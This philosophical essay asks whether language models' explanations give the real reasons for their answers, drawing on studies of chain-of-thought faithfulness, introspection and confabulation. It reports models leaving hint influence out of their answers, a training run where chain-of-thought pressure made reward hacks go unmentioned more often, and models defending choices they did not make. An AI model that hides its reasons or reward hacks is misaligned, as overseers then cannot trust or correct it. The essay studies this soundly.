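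A hint can also affect a model the way position may have affected the shopper. The professor's opinion might make an argument for B look convincing, and the argument might then lead the model to B. The chain of thought would leave out part of the explanation, but the argument could still be a reason for which the model believed the answer. To find out, researchers would have to change the argument and see whether the answer changed too. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude models by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. How much the answers depended on the text varied widely between tasks.

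A model's written reasoning sometimes comes too late to affect its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who probed models' activations and found that models often settle on an answer early and then keep writing out reasoning. Although this later reasoning appears before the stated answer, it plays much the same role as an explanation given afterward.

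Most of these experiments use hints that point to wrong answers, because that makes their influence easy to see. In the bridge case, the user's expectation and the inspection report point to the same answer, so the model might give that answer with or without the user's remark. The closest evidence is Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, which Young summarizes. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, a model will rarely mention a user's correct opinion, even when the opinion has influenced it.

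### What the answer leaves out

Users often see only a model's final answer, sometimes with a short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* uses nearly the same data to compare models' chains of thought with their answers. Young took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint and searched both texts for words connected with the hint. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

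The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought contained such words 93% of the time, but its answers never did. Qwen3.5-27B used the words in its chain of thought but not in its answer in 19.6% of cases. The word search was fairly crude. For hints about the grader, it looked for "evaluation" and "scoring", which could easily appear for other reasons, and it would have missed a paraphrase.

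The prompt asked the models only to choose one of four options, not to explain their choice, although the title suggests that they were keeping something back. An answer of "B" with a sentence about chemistry leaves out most of the chain of thought, including respectable considerations, but leaving something out isn't the same as giving a false reason.

Young suggests that the gap is a by-product of training rather than deception. If training rewards only the answer, a model may learn to leave anything that would look suspicious out of the answer but keep it in the chain of thought, where it is useful. The results don't test this explanation, but a user who sees only the answer is missing evidence either way.

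### Training on the chain of thought

A chain of thought may become less informative if training puts pressure on its content. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. Google used the run to estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought, and looked at how often the model mentioned its *reward hacks*, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

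According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the model's chain of thought rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the chain of thought was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that direct pressure on the chain of thought caused the drop in mentions.

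Suppose that the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model would still have mentioned most of its hacks, and all of the increase would have been in hacks it didn't mention.

Similarly, if raters prefer answers that cite an inspection report to answers that cite the user's own opinion, a model can learn to cite the report regardless of what its answer was based on. Its failure to mention the opinion would then be better evidence of what raters prefer than of the basis of the answer. Researchers also couldn't conclude that the model had stopped taking the opinion to be evidence, because its activations might still represent the opinion that way.

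### Adding 36 and 59

A well-known example of a mistaken after-the-fact explanation involves arithmetic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One set of pathways estimated the sum, another used the 6 and the 9 to find that its last digit was 5, and together they produced 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This explains why 95 is correct, but not how the model got it. Both methods use the last digits, but the researchers found nothing that corresponded to carrying the 1, and the reply left out the estimating.

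Text written by people contains many explanations of carrying but no descriptions of this model's own method. If the model learned to explain sums from that text but learned to do them another way, its explanations would match the text rather than its method.

The model's explanation gave the wrong steps, which is worse than leaving out the low-level processes behind them. People can't report what their neurons are doing either, but they can cite an estimate of a sum's size when explaining an answer, because the estimate is a step in the calculation.

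The example also shows that a model can be right about support while being wrong about what moved it. The school method does establish that the sum is 95, and the model may well believe that it does. (Whether offering this explanation could *give* the model a basis for its answer is a separate question.)

### Do wrong explanations show that basing is missing?

Chacón Sartori's conclusion that models' outputs lack proper basing also rests on models' mistaken explanations, but these were mistaken in a different sense. In the experiments on compilers and training settings, an explanation counted as correct if the model's hypothesis matched what later happened to the program or the training run, whether or not it matched what had caused the model's answer.

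One of Chacón Sartori's own cases seems to support the opposite conclusion. The model identified that a change of training method had made the gradients spike. (Gradients are the numbers that determine how far each training step changes the weights.) It then recommended gradient clipping, which limits those numbers. Clipping raised the error on held-out data from 0.77 to 1.17. But limiting the gradients is what someone would try because they thought the gradients were too large, so it looks very much as if the model based its recommendation on its diagnosis.

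In the compiler experiment, 72% of the actions succeeded and 41% of the explanations were correct, so both could have happened together in anywhere from 13% to 41% of attempts. Even if we knew the exact overlap, we would learn only whether correct explanations and successful actions tend to occur together, not whether the explanations produced the actions. To test that, researchers could replace the model's diagnosis with a different one before it acts and see whether it chooses a different remedy.

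Chacón Sartori also discusses an expert craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but can't say why. The craftsman counts as having a basing relation because his actions come reliably from his experience. On this view, models are the reverse, since they always have an explanation but don't act on it. But another craftsman might explain his skill with a wrong theory, and his actions would still come from his experience. The compiler results don't rule out that the model is like this second craftsman.

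Chacón Sartori also points out that models did worse when they received more feedback, and would expect them to improve if they based their outputs on the accumulated evidence. But models could do worse and still base their outputs on that evidence. People can also do worse when they have too many noisy measurements, probably because they base their decisions on some of the noise.

The experiments do show that a fluent explanation is a poor guide to whether the model understands why its action will work. This matters for theories that count a belief as *properly* based only if the support belief is justified. A model that recommends a change because it expects fewer cache misses may have a reason, but Ye would not count its belief as properly based if it has no good grounds for that expectation.

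### Reporting learned preferences

Some experiments suggest that models have some access to what goes on inside them. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would respond in simple hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's responses from examples of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it was using information about itself that the examples didn't provide. But this advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, and a model that can predict its answer may still not know why it gives that answer.

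Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to asking about reasons. They trained models to give particular weights (degrees of importance, not network parameters) to different attributes of the options they chose between. Suppose a model has learned to choose between flats, and gives a difference in rent three times as much weight as a comparable difference in size. Researchers can work out that ratio from the model's choices, ask it how much weight it gives each attribute, and compare the two.

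The models' reports were accurate. If the trained preferences are arbitrary enough, a model can't report them correctly just by guessing what most people care about. Further training on explaining their decisions improved the reports, and the improvement carried over to other complex decisions, including ones the researchers hadn't trained the models to make. So the failure to mention hints doesn't show that models can never say what influences them.

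These reports still describe what *generally* influences a model's answers, not what influenced a particular one. Someone might know that they usually choose flats by rent but fail to notice that they chose this one for the view. Similarly, a model might accurately report that it usually gives inspection reports more weight than users' opinions, even in a conversation where the user's opinion determined its answer.

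Giving an attribute a lot of weight is also not the same as believing that it is a good reason. A model trained to give rent a lot of weight might report that it does so, and add that rent shouldn't count for so much. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment can confirm the first claim, but a doxastic theorist would be at least as interested in the second.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, reached a more negative result on a different question. They asked models which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, but Song and colleagues found that they did not.

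This test is demanding, but it is the right one for self-access, because a model can report its reasons accurately by inferring them from evidence available to anyone. If a prompt contains a professor's opinion and the model gives the professor's answer, an outside reader could guess that the opinion influenced the answer, and the model could reach the same conclusion by reading the transcript. Its report might be faithful, but it wouldn't show that the model had any special way of knowing its reasons.

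Both results can be true, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without that training. Plunkett and colleagues also found that training helped. Perhaps self-access is a skill that ordinary training develops unevenly.

### Injected thoughts

Another group of experiments tests whether models can detect a change to their activations that does not appear in the text. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that resembles steering. A researcher finds the pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, tells the model that "thoughts" may be injected into it, and adds the pattern on only some trials. Models sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 identified an injected concept as text in capital letters.

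The most important detail is that the model reported noticing something before its text showed any sign of the injected concept. So it couldn't have found out by reading what it had written, as someone might realize they are angry when they hear themselves shouting. Something inside the model must have registered the change.

Later studies show how easily such a test could go wrong. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) includes a prompt stating that half the trials will contain an injected thought and instructing the model to start its answer with 1 for "no" and 2 for "yes". A model that always wrote 2 would be marked correct on every trial with an injection, so the results mean little without the rate of false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also requires the model to report noticing the thought before or while naming the concept. A response doesn't pass if it denies any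 injection and describes only the model's usual thoughts about the concept, because the injection may only have made that word more likely.

A model's denial can be wrong too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When they asked about it, the model normally denied that anything had happened. But the words its intermediate layers favoured gave clear signs that it had detected the injection. These signs weakened in the last layers, just before the model produced its reply.

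They then gave the model a document arguing that introspection is possible for AI systems. Its detection rate for injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%, so the document did more than make the model readier to say yes. The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts had been injected, with the information its replies carried about the concept rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common, so the model was still far from reliable.

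The result is a reason not to take a model's description of itself at face value, whether it claims or denies access to what caused its answer. A model that denies having access may be repeating what people usually write about language models. The model tested here had information about its own earlier activations but didn't report it until something in its context made such a report seem reasonable.

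Even so, knowing one's reasons takes much more than detecting an injected concept. A model that detects the concept *cracks* has reported something about what is active in it, but not that the thought of cracks led it to call the bridge unsafe, or that it takes cracks to be evidence of danger. The concept isn't a belief either, since someone can think about cracks without believing that anything is cracked.

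The reports may not be reliable about content either. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) concludes that what models detect doesn't depend on which concept is involved. A model with only that ability could detect that something had disturbed its activations without identifying what it was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest that at least one model can do somewhat better. The difference matters for the bridge example because a model that could detect only that something had influenced it couldn't identify whether it was the inspection report or the user's remark.

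## Could the explanation itself supply the missing belief?

In variant D of the bridge case, the model calls the bridge unsafe without any belief about what the cracks are evidence for. The user asks why, and the model replies that the main girder is cracked, which makes the bridge dangerous. This explanation can't have helped produce the answer, because it came afterward. But in writing it, the model may come to believe that the cracks are a good reason, and on some theories that would give it a reason it didn't have before.

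### What an explanation might show

The sentence "The main girder is cracked, which makes the bridge dangerous" could be related to a support belief in three ways:

- The model already believed that such cracks are dangerous, and the sentence is evidence of this.
- The model comes to believe it in the course of explaining itself, much as Harman's student Albert would first see the point of his failed exam when someone asked him to justify his belief.
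- The model believes nothing of the kind, and writes the sentence because explanations of such answers usually look like that.

A model can report a choice in the same words whether or not it made one earlier. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The models had not made a choice at that point. Every run had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state, so nothing specific to one run could have favoured option 8 over option 3. When the researchers asked about the choice, the answers were spread across all ten options.

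When the researchers wrote a choice into the context, the models assigned it about 99.9% probability. When they let a model pick an option and left its pick in the conversation, its later preference matched that pick about 99% of the time. So a model that tells a user what it secretly chose may be making the choice as it reports it, but it will then stick to that choice.

The experiment shows that a model can confidently report something that wasn't settled until it made the report. It doesn't show that models lack support beliefs before they explain themselves. Unlike a secret choice, which has to vary between runs, a belief that cracks are dangerous can be the same in every run because the weights are the same.

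*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is more sceptical about explanations. Six models tried to identify which answer a seventeen-year-old had written. The researchers then told each model the truth and asked it to explain its reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model, and in the passages the researchers read, it used these words to describe its own reasoning. Yet when the models did not know the truth, it was the least accurate and most confident of the six. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as a genre of plausible text than as a record of the process behind the judgement.

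That conclusion is only partly convincing as a claim about belief. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek V4 could not apply its diagnosis to the next case. A doctor might sincerely believe that a stereotype led her to misjudge a patient, and still make the same mistake the next day. Naming a bias is poor evidence of good judgement, but the explanation may still express a belief.

### Acquiring a reason by giving it

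If Leite is right that people can acquire a reason by sincerely citing it, a sincere explanation in variant D makes the cracks the model's reason from then on.

This changes what the belief's standing depends on. Before the explanation, discovering that the cracks were only scratches in the paint would not have taken away the model's reason, because the cracks weren't its reason. Discovering this afterwards would leave the belief without the support the model had claimed for it.

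The explanation can't change what produced the answer, though. "Why did you say that?" might mean "What led you to say it?" or "What is your reason for thinking it?" If the user's remark produced the answer, "because of the cracks" could be false as an answer to the first question but true as an answer to the second. A user who wants to know whether the model was just agreeing with them is asking the first question, and a reason that the model acquired afterwards doesn't answer it.

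Neta goes further and treats basing itself as an act that creates the relation it refers to. On this account, someone who bases a belief on a reason R picks out an explanatory link between R and the belief, thinks of that link as what justifies the belief, and thereby makes the link exist. Neta compares this to saying "I hereby pronounce you husband and wife", which makes the couple married.

It matters whether the causal link or the belief about it comes first. Neta adapts Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to let go of the rope and let his companion fall. This desire makes him so nervous that he trembles and lets go. Suppose the desire also causes him to think that this link between his desire and his letting go justifies him. The desire is still not the reason for which he let go, because the link didn't depend on his thinking of it that way.

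Similarly, it wouldn't be enough for the model to notice that the cracks had affected its answer and approve. On Neta's view, the cracks must explain the belief, and must do so because the model treats them as a justification. So in variant D, the explanation must change what sustains the belief. If the model would go on calling the bridge unsafe whatever it learned about the cracks, its explanation has not given it a new reason.

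### Does the explanation pass Korcz's conditions?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Korcz's reflective route, both R and the belief that *p* must help cause the support belief. Variant D seemed to meet this condition, because the model writes its explanation with the inspection report and its own answer in its context.

But Korcz requires the *belief* that *p* to contribute, and the context contains the *sentence* "The bridge is unsafe". If the model would have written the same explanation after someone else put that sentence into the conversation, the sentence might account for the explanation without any contribution from a belief that the bridge is unsafe.

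The comparison with Ezekiel raises a different problem, because Exidor could have persuaded him that his faith supported any belief. Training might have a similar effect on a model if it left the model ready to defend any answer with whatever information it was given. Suppose the model would have explained that green paint makes bridges dangerous if the report had mentioned only that the bridge was green. Its remark about the cracks would then be right only by luck.

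Still, the model's case differs somewhat from Ezekiel's, because he got his support belief from Exidor, while the model gets its belief from the report and the answer through a bad habit. Korcz's conditions concern where a support belief comes from, not how discriminating the believer is, so the model could meet them. I think Ye's notion of proper basing describes the fault better. Even if the cracks came to sustain the model's belief because it took them to support *p*, it would not be justified in taking them that way, so its belief would not be properly based on them.

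### Defending an answer one did not give

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people and models notice when someone credits them with a choice they didn't make. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9% of the swaps.

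One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name "morning star" with Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Other participants didn't report the swap but wrote justifications that fitted their original choice, so some trace of that choice had apparently survived.

Wu then ran a similar test on 15 models. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The next message thanked it for preferring the *other* response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it as focused and clear when told it had preferred that response.

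In another version, the models gave only the letter of their choice, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly worse at catching the swap, one became better, and six caught it almost every time in both versions. Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by matching it against what they wrote earlier rather than by monitoring themselves.

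This matters a great deal if an explanation is supposed to be evidence of an earlier belief, but less if it is supposed to create a reason. A person who has to check their notes to find out what they concluded can still believe the conclusion and defend it sincerely. On Leite's view or Korcz's, an explanation requires the model to hold the belief it is defending, however it knows that it does. DeepSeek-R1's results are worrying even by that standard, because it argued for the other response while its chosen letter was still in the conversation.

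A more charitable interpretation is that the models sometimes changed their minds when they looked at the responses again, since they were more likely to accept the mistake when their original preference was weak. They may also have been deferring to the person they were talking to. When Wu's messages described the choice correctly but explicitly pressed the model to change it, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models. Wu left out the other two because their version of the test was flawed. A model that gives way this easily might defend almost anything without believing it.

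An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests that some models consult their earlier activations, not just the text, to judge whether a word in their reply was intentional. Researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply, and in its next reply the model usually called the word an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional, even though the text was the same. The ability was unreliable, and according to the paper, models often add details about their experiences that may be made up.

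An explanation that begins as a confabulation can still give people a real attitude that they go on to act on. Wu cites studies in which researchers secretly switched people's choices between faces, and the people carried the false preference into later choices. In other studies Wu cites, reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

### When the explanation is written

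A sentence about the cracks can help produce the answer only if the model writes it before the answer, in its chain of thought. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that inserting a reason into a model's chain of thought often changed its answer. When they later asked about the change, the models usually gave a different reason. So even when a reason is written in time to affect the answer, the later explanation may give another one instead.

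In a small comparison, a model attributed an instruction to the user when it appeared in the user's message, but treated the same instruction as its own decision when it appeared in the chain of thought. This suggests that what a model treats as its own depends partly on where the text appears, so "I decided" is rather weak evidence of a commitment.

If the model writes the sentence after its answer, the sentence can still affect later replies. If the user next asks whether lorries should use the bridge, the model's context will include its explanation, which can affect this reply just as a chain of thought could have affected the first one. On Ye's theory, the cracks could be the model's reason from then on if they lead it to keep believing that the bridge is unsafe, and do so because it takes them to be a sign of danger.

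A model computes nothing between replies, so it isn't obvious what "goes on believing" means for it. Perhaps it still believes that the bridge is unsafe as long as it would say so again if asked. We would then have to find out whether it would say so because of the cracks or would just be repeating a verdict already in the text.

When the conversation ends, the explanation is gone unless the user or the software saves it. The model then loses its belief about this particular bridge along with its reason for it, which is not much like forgetting a reason. Keeling's character Lizzy still rejects a theory in epistemology after forgetting the argument that persuaded her, and Keeling thinks the argument is no longer her reason. If the user pasted only the verdict into a new conversation, the model would be closer to Lizzy's position, but Lizzy admits she can't remember the argument, whereas a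 model might well make one up.

### If you have a reason, can you say what it is?

Keeling's claim that people can identify the reasons for which they believe things rests on two premises:

1. If someone believes *p* for the reason R, then R makes their believing *p* intelligible to them.
2. R can do this only if they are in a position to ascribe that reason to themselves, that is, to form a justified true belief that it is their reason.

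So anyone who believes for a reason is in a position to ascribe it to themselves, provided they have the necessary concepts and abilities.

The case of Clara supports the first premise. She reads in the newspaper that the president is in town and thinks the article is a good reason to believe it, but she doesn't form the belief. That afternoon she acquires a reliable sixth sense, without knowing it, and this sense makes her believe that the president is in town. When someone asks why she believes this, nothing comes to mind. Clara has a support belief but, unlike Oscar, no suitable cause, and the article isn't her reason for believing that the president is in town.

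Keeling connects this with responsibility. People who reason responsibly need to be able to check the reasons their beliefs are based on, and they can't do that if they have no idea what those reasons are. Knowing that *some* good reason exists, as Clara does, is not enough.

A language model in Clara's position would have the article in its context and would almost certainly cite it if asked for its reason. Keeling's examples depend on someone being baffled by a belief that has come from nowhere, but a model trained to answer questions will hardly ever sound baffled, so its fluency is no sign that its reasons are intelligible to it.

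Keeling suggests that people find out why they believe it will rain by considering what good reasons there are to believe it, and then citing the clouds. A model that looks through its context for good grounds for its answer does much the same thing. This method works if the considerations that a thinker regards as good reasons are usually the ones that led to its belief or answer. The experiments with hints show that for models they often aren't.

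One false explanation doesn't show that a model has no reason, because Keeling allows that people confabulate. Something would have to systematically prevent the model from identifying what led to its answer. If Suki has four reasons for thinking that a politician is awful and forgets one until later in the day, it is still one of her reasons, since she needed only a little time or a reminder to recall it. But Keeling says that a motive someone has repressed too deeply to discover isn't a reason for which they believe anything.

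Suppose the user's expectation influenced the model because the model took it to be evidence. Ye would count the expectation as a reason for which the model believes that the bridge is unsafe. Keeling would not count it if the model had the relevant concepts but could never find out that the expectation was its reason. Training that merely discouraged the model from mentioning users' opinions wouldn't rule out the expectation in this way, because the model might still be able to form the belief that the expectation was its reason.

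Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model is a borderline case. It became much better at detecting injected concepts after reading about introspection, which looks more like Suki's lapse than like repression. But a whole document gives more help than a simple reminder, and the model still missed most of the injections. The experiment also didn't test whether the model could identify its reasons.

Because Keeling exempts infants and animals, she accepts that an adult might have no reason for a belief when a cat whose belief came about in the same way would have one. Similarly, a simple model could believe that a bridge is unsafe for the reason that its girder is cracked, while a more sophisticated model influenced by the cracks in exactly the same way would believe it for no reason. I find that hard to accept as an account of having a reason. It makes more sense as an account of responsible belief,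 because we expect more of those who can check their reasons.

### What would make an explanation sincere?

Leite's view requires the appeal to be sincere, and the obvious test of sincerity is whether the speaker believes what they say. This creates a problem for variant D. If the model must already believe that the cracks support its answer before it can sincerely cite them, citing them can't give it that belief. Albert's case suggests a solution. He forms the support belief when he is asked "why?", and his sincere appeal then makes the exam his reason. A model could do the same if it formed the support belief while working out its reply. Researchers would then need to look for the belief in the model's activations as it writes the explanation, rather than as it writes the answer.

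Another approach is to ask what the explanation commits the model to. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies Robert Brandom's theory that asserting something means taking responsibility for it. Other people can draw out the assertion's consequences and point to conflicts with the speaker's other claims. A speaker who can't resolve a conflict loses the right to one of the claims and should withdraw it.

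In November 2025, Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It recommended regulation instead, partly because such companions can provide "genuine comfort". Muhammad then used more loaded terms, such as "commodification of intimacy", and asked it to reconsider. It replied that these concerns strengthened the case for regulation, but that a ban was still wrong, since we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them.

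Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found the companions made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. Claude agreed that this conflicted with its earlier claims, and said a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said its claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a revision would involve without fully making one.

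This seems too harsh. Being asked to suppose that a claim is false is no reason to withdraw it, and "if the data showed" is a natural way to respond to invented data. The claim about comfort might also be true even if the studies were real, since many things comfort people in the evening but make them worse off over a year.

Muhammad grants that the test is small and that people hedge in the same way, but replies that people's lapses occur within a social practice that can correct them. Others can remind someone of what they said last week and hold them to it, whereas readers mostly supply the continuity in Claude's answers. This is a stronger argument, at least about what happens between conversations. Within a single conversation, though, a user can quote the model's explanation back to it and ask it to withdraw either the explanation or the answer. We can test whether it does so appropriately.

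One might object that this asks too much of explanations. A user who asks why the bridge is unsafe may want to hear what is wrong with it, not how the model works. On this view, an explanation should give the user good reasons but need not describe the mechanism. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* says that explanations end in shared background knowledge, from which a few short inferences lead to the answer. An explanation that starts from common knowledge about cracked girders can reach the answer this way even if the cracks had no influence on the model.

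I think this is right about what many users need. But an explanation that meets this standard shows only that there are good reasons to believe the bridge is unsafe, which is propositional justification. A textbook can supply that without believing anything. For the model's own belief to be based on the cracks, the model itself has to treat them as a reason, as the user does.

### Refuting the stated reason

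Neta considers and then rejects a simple account of basing that suggests how to test this. Suppose So-Hyun identifies the dog from what she remembers about the breed, and doesn't trust the friend who also identified it. Her belief would lose its justification if she learned that her memory was wrong, but not if she learned that her friend hadn't identified the dog. On the simple account, this difference makes the memory her reason. Neta objects that the account reverses the explanation, and that her belief is vulnerable in this way because the memory is her reason. But the vulnerability can still be a good sign of basing, even if it isn't what basing is.

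After the model has cited the cracks, researchers could continue the conversation in three separate copies. In the first, they tell the model that the cracks were scratches in the paint, and in the second, that cracks of this kind are harmless. In the third, the user says they had a different bridge in mind when they said they expected it to be unsafe. If the model's belief now rests on the cracks alone, the model should give up its answer in the first two copies and keep it in the third.

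The model might instead keep its answer and cite another reason, such as rust on the bearings. That could be reasonable if the report mentions serious rust, since people do change their reasons for a belief. But if researchers refute that reason too, and the model then cites the bridge's age and later the weather, its belief probably wasn't based on any of these reasons.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) uses a related method. A model answers a question about a text, identifies the words that led to its answer, and changes them so that its answer should change. For the bridge, the model might replace "cracked" with "sound". Researchers should show the altered report to a fresh copy, which can't just follow what the model has said about its reasons. If the fresh copy still calls the bridge unsafe, the model was wrong about what its answer depended on. This tests whether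 the explanation is accurate, but not whether it gave the model a new reason.

To test that, researchers could refute the claim about the cracks in two sets of conversations, one where the model has explained its answer and one where it hasn't. Suppose it drops the answer 80% of the time after explaining it and 50% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that it drops the answer 10% of the time in both sets when they refute a detail it never cited, so it isn't just yielding to any correction. The explanation would then have made the answer depend more on the cracks, as we would expect if it had helped to make them the model's reason.

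The explanation might have had this effect just by drawing attention to the cracks, whoever wrote it. To test this, a third set of conversations could include the same explanation but attribute it to another model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep its earlier answer when it could see that answer. When researchers attributed the answer to another model, the model being tested changed its mind about as often with the answer visible (33.2%) as with it hidden (31.3%). But the study measured a model's tendency to keep its own answer, and a model committed to a reason would also be quicker to give up the answer when the reason failed.
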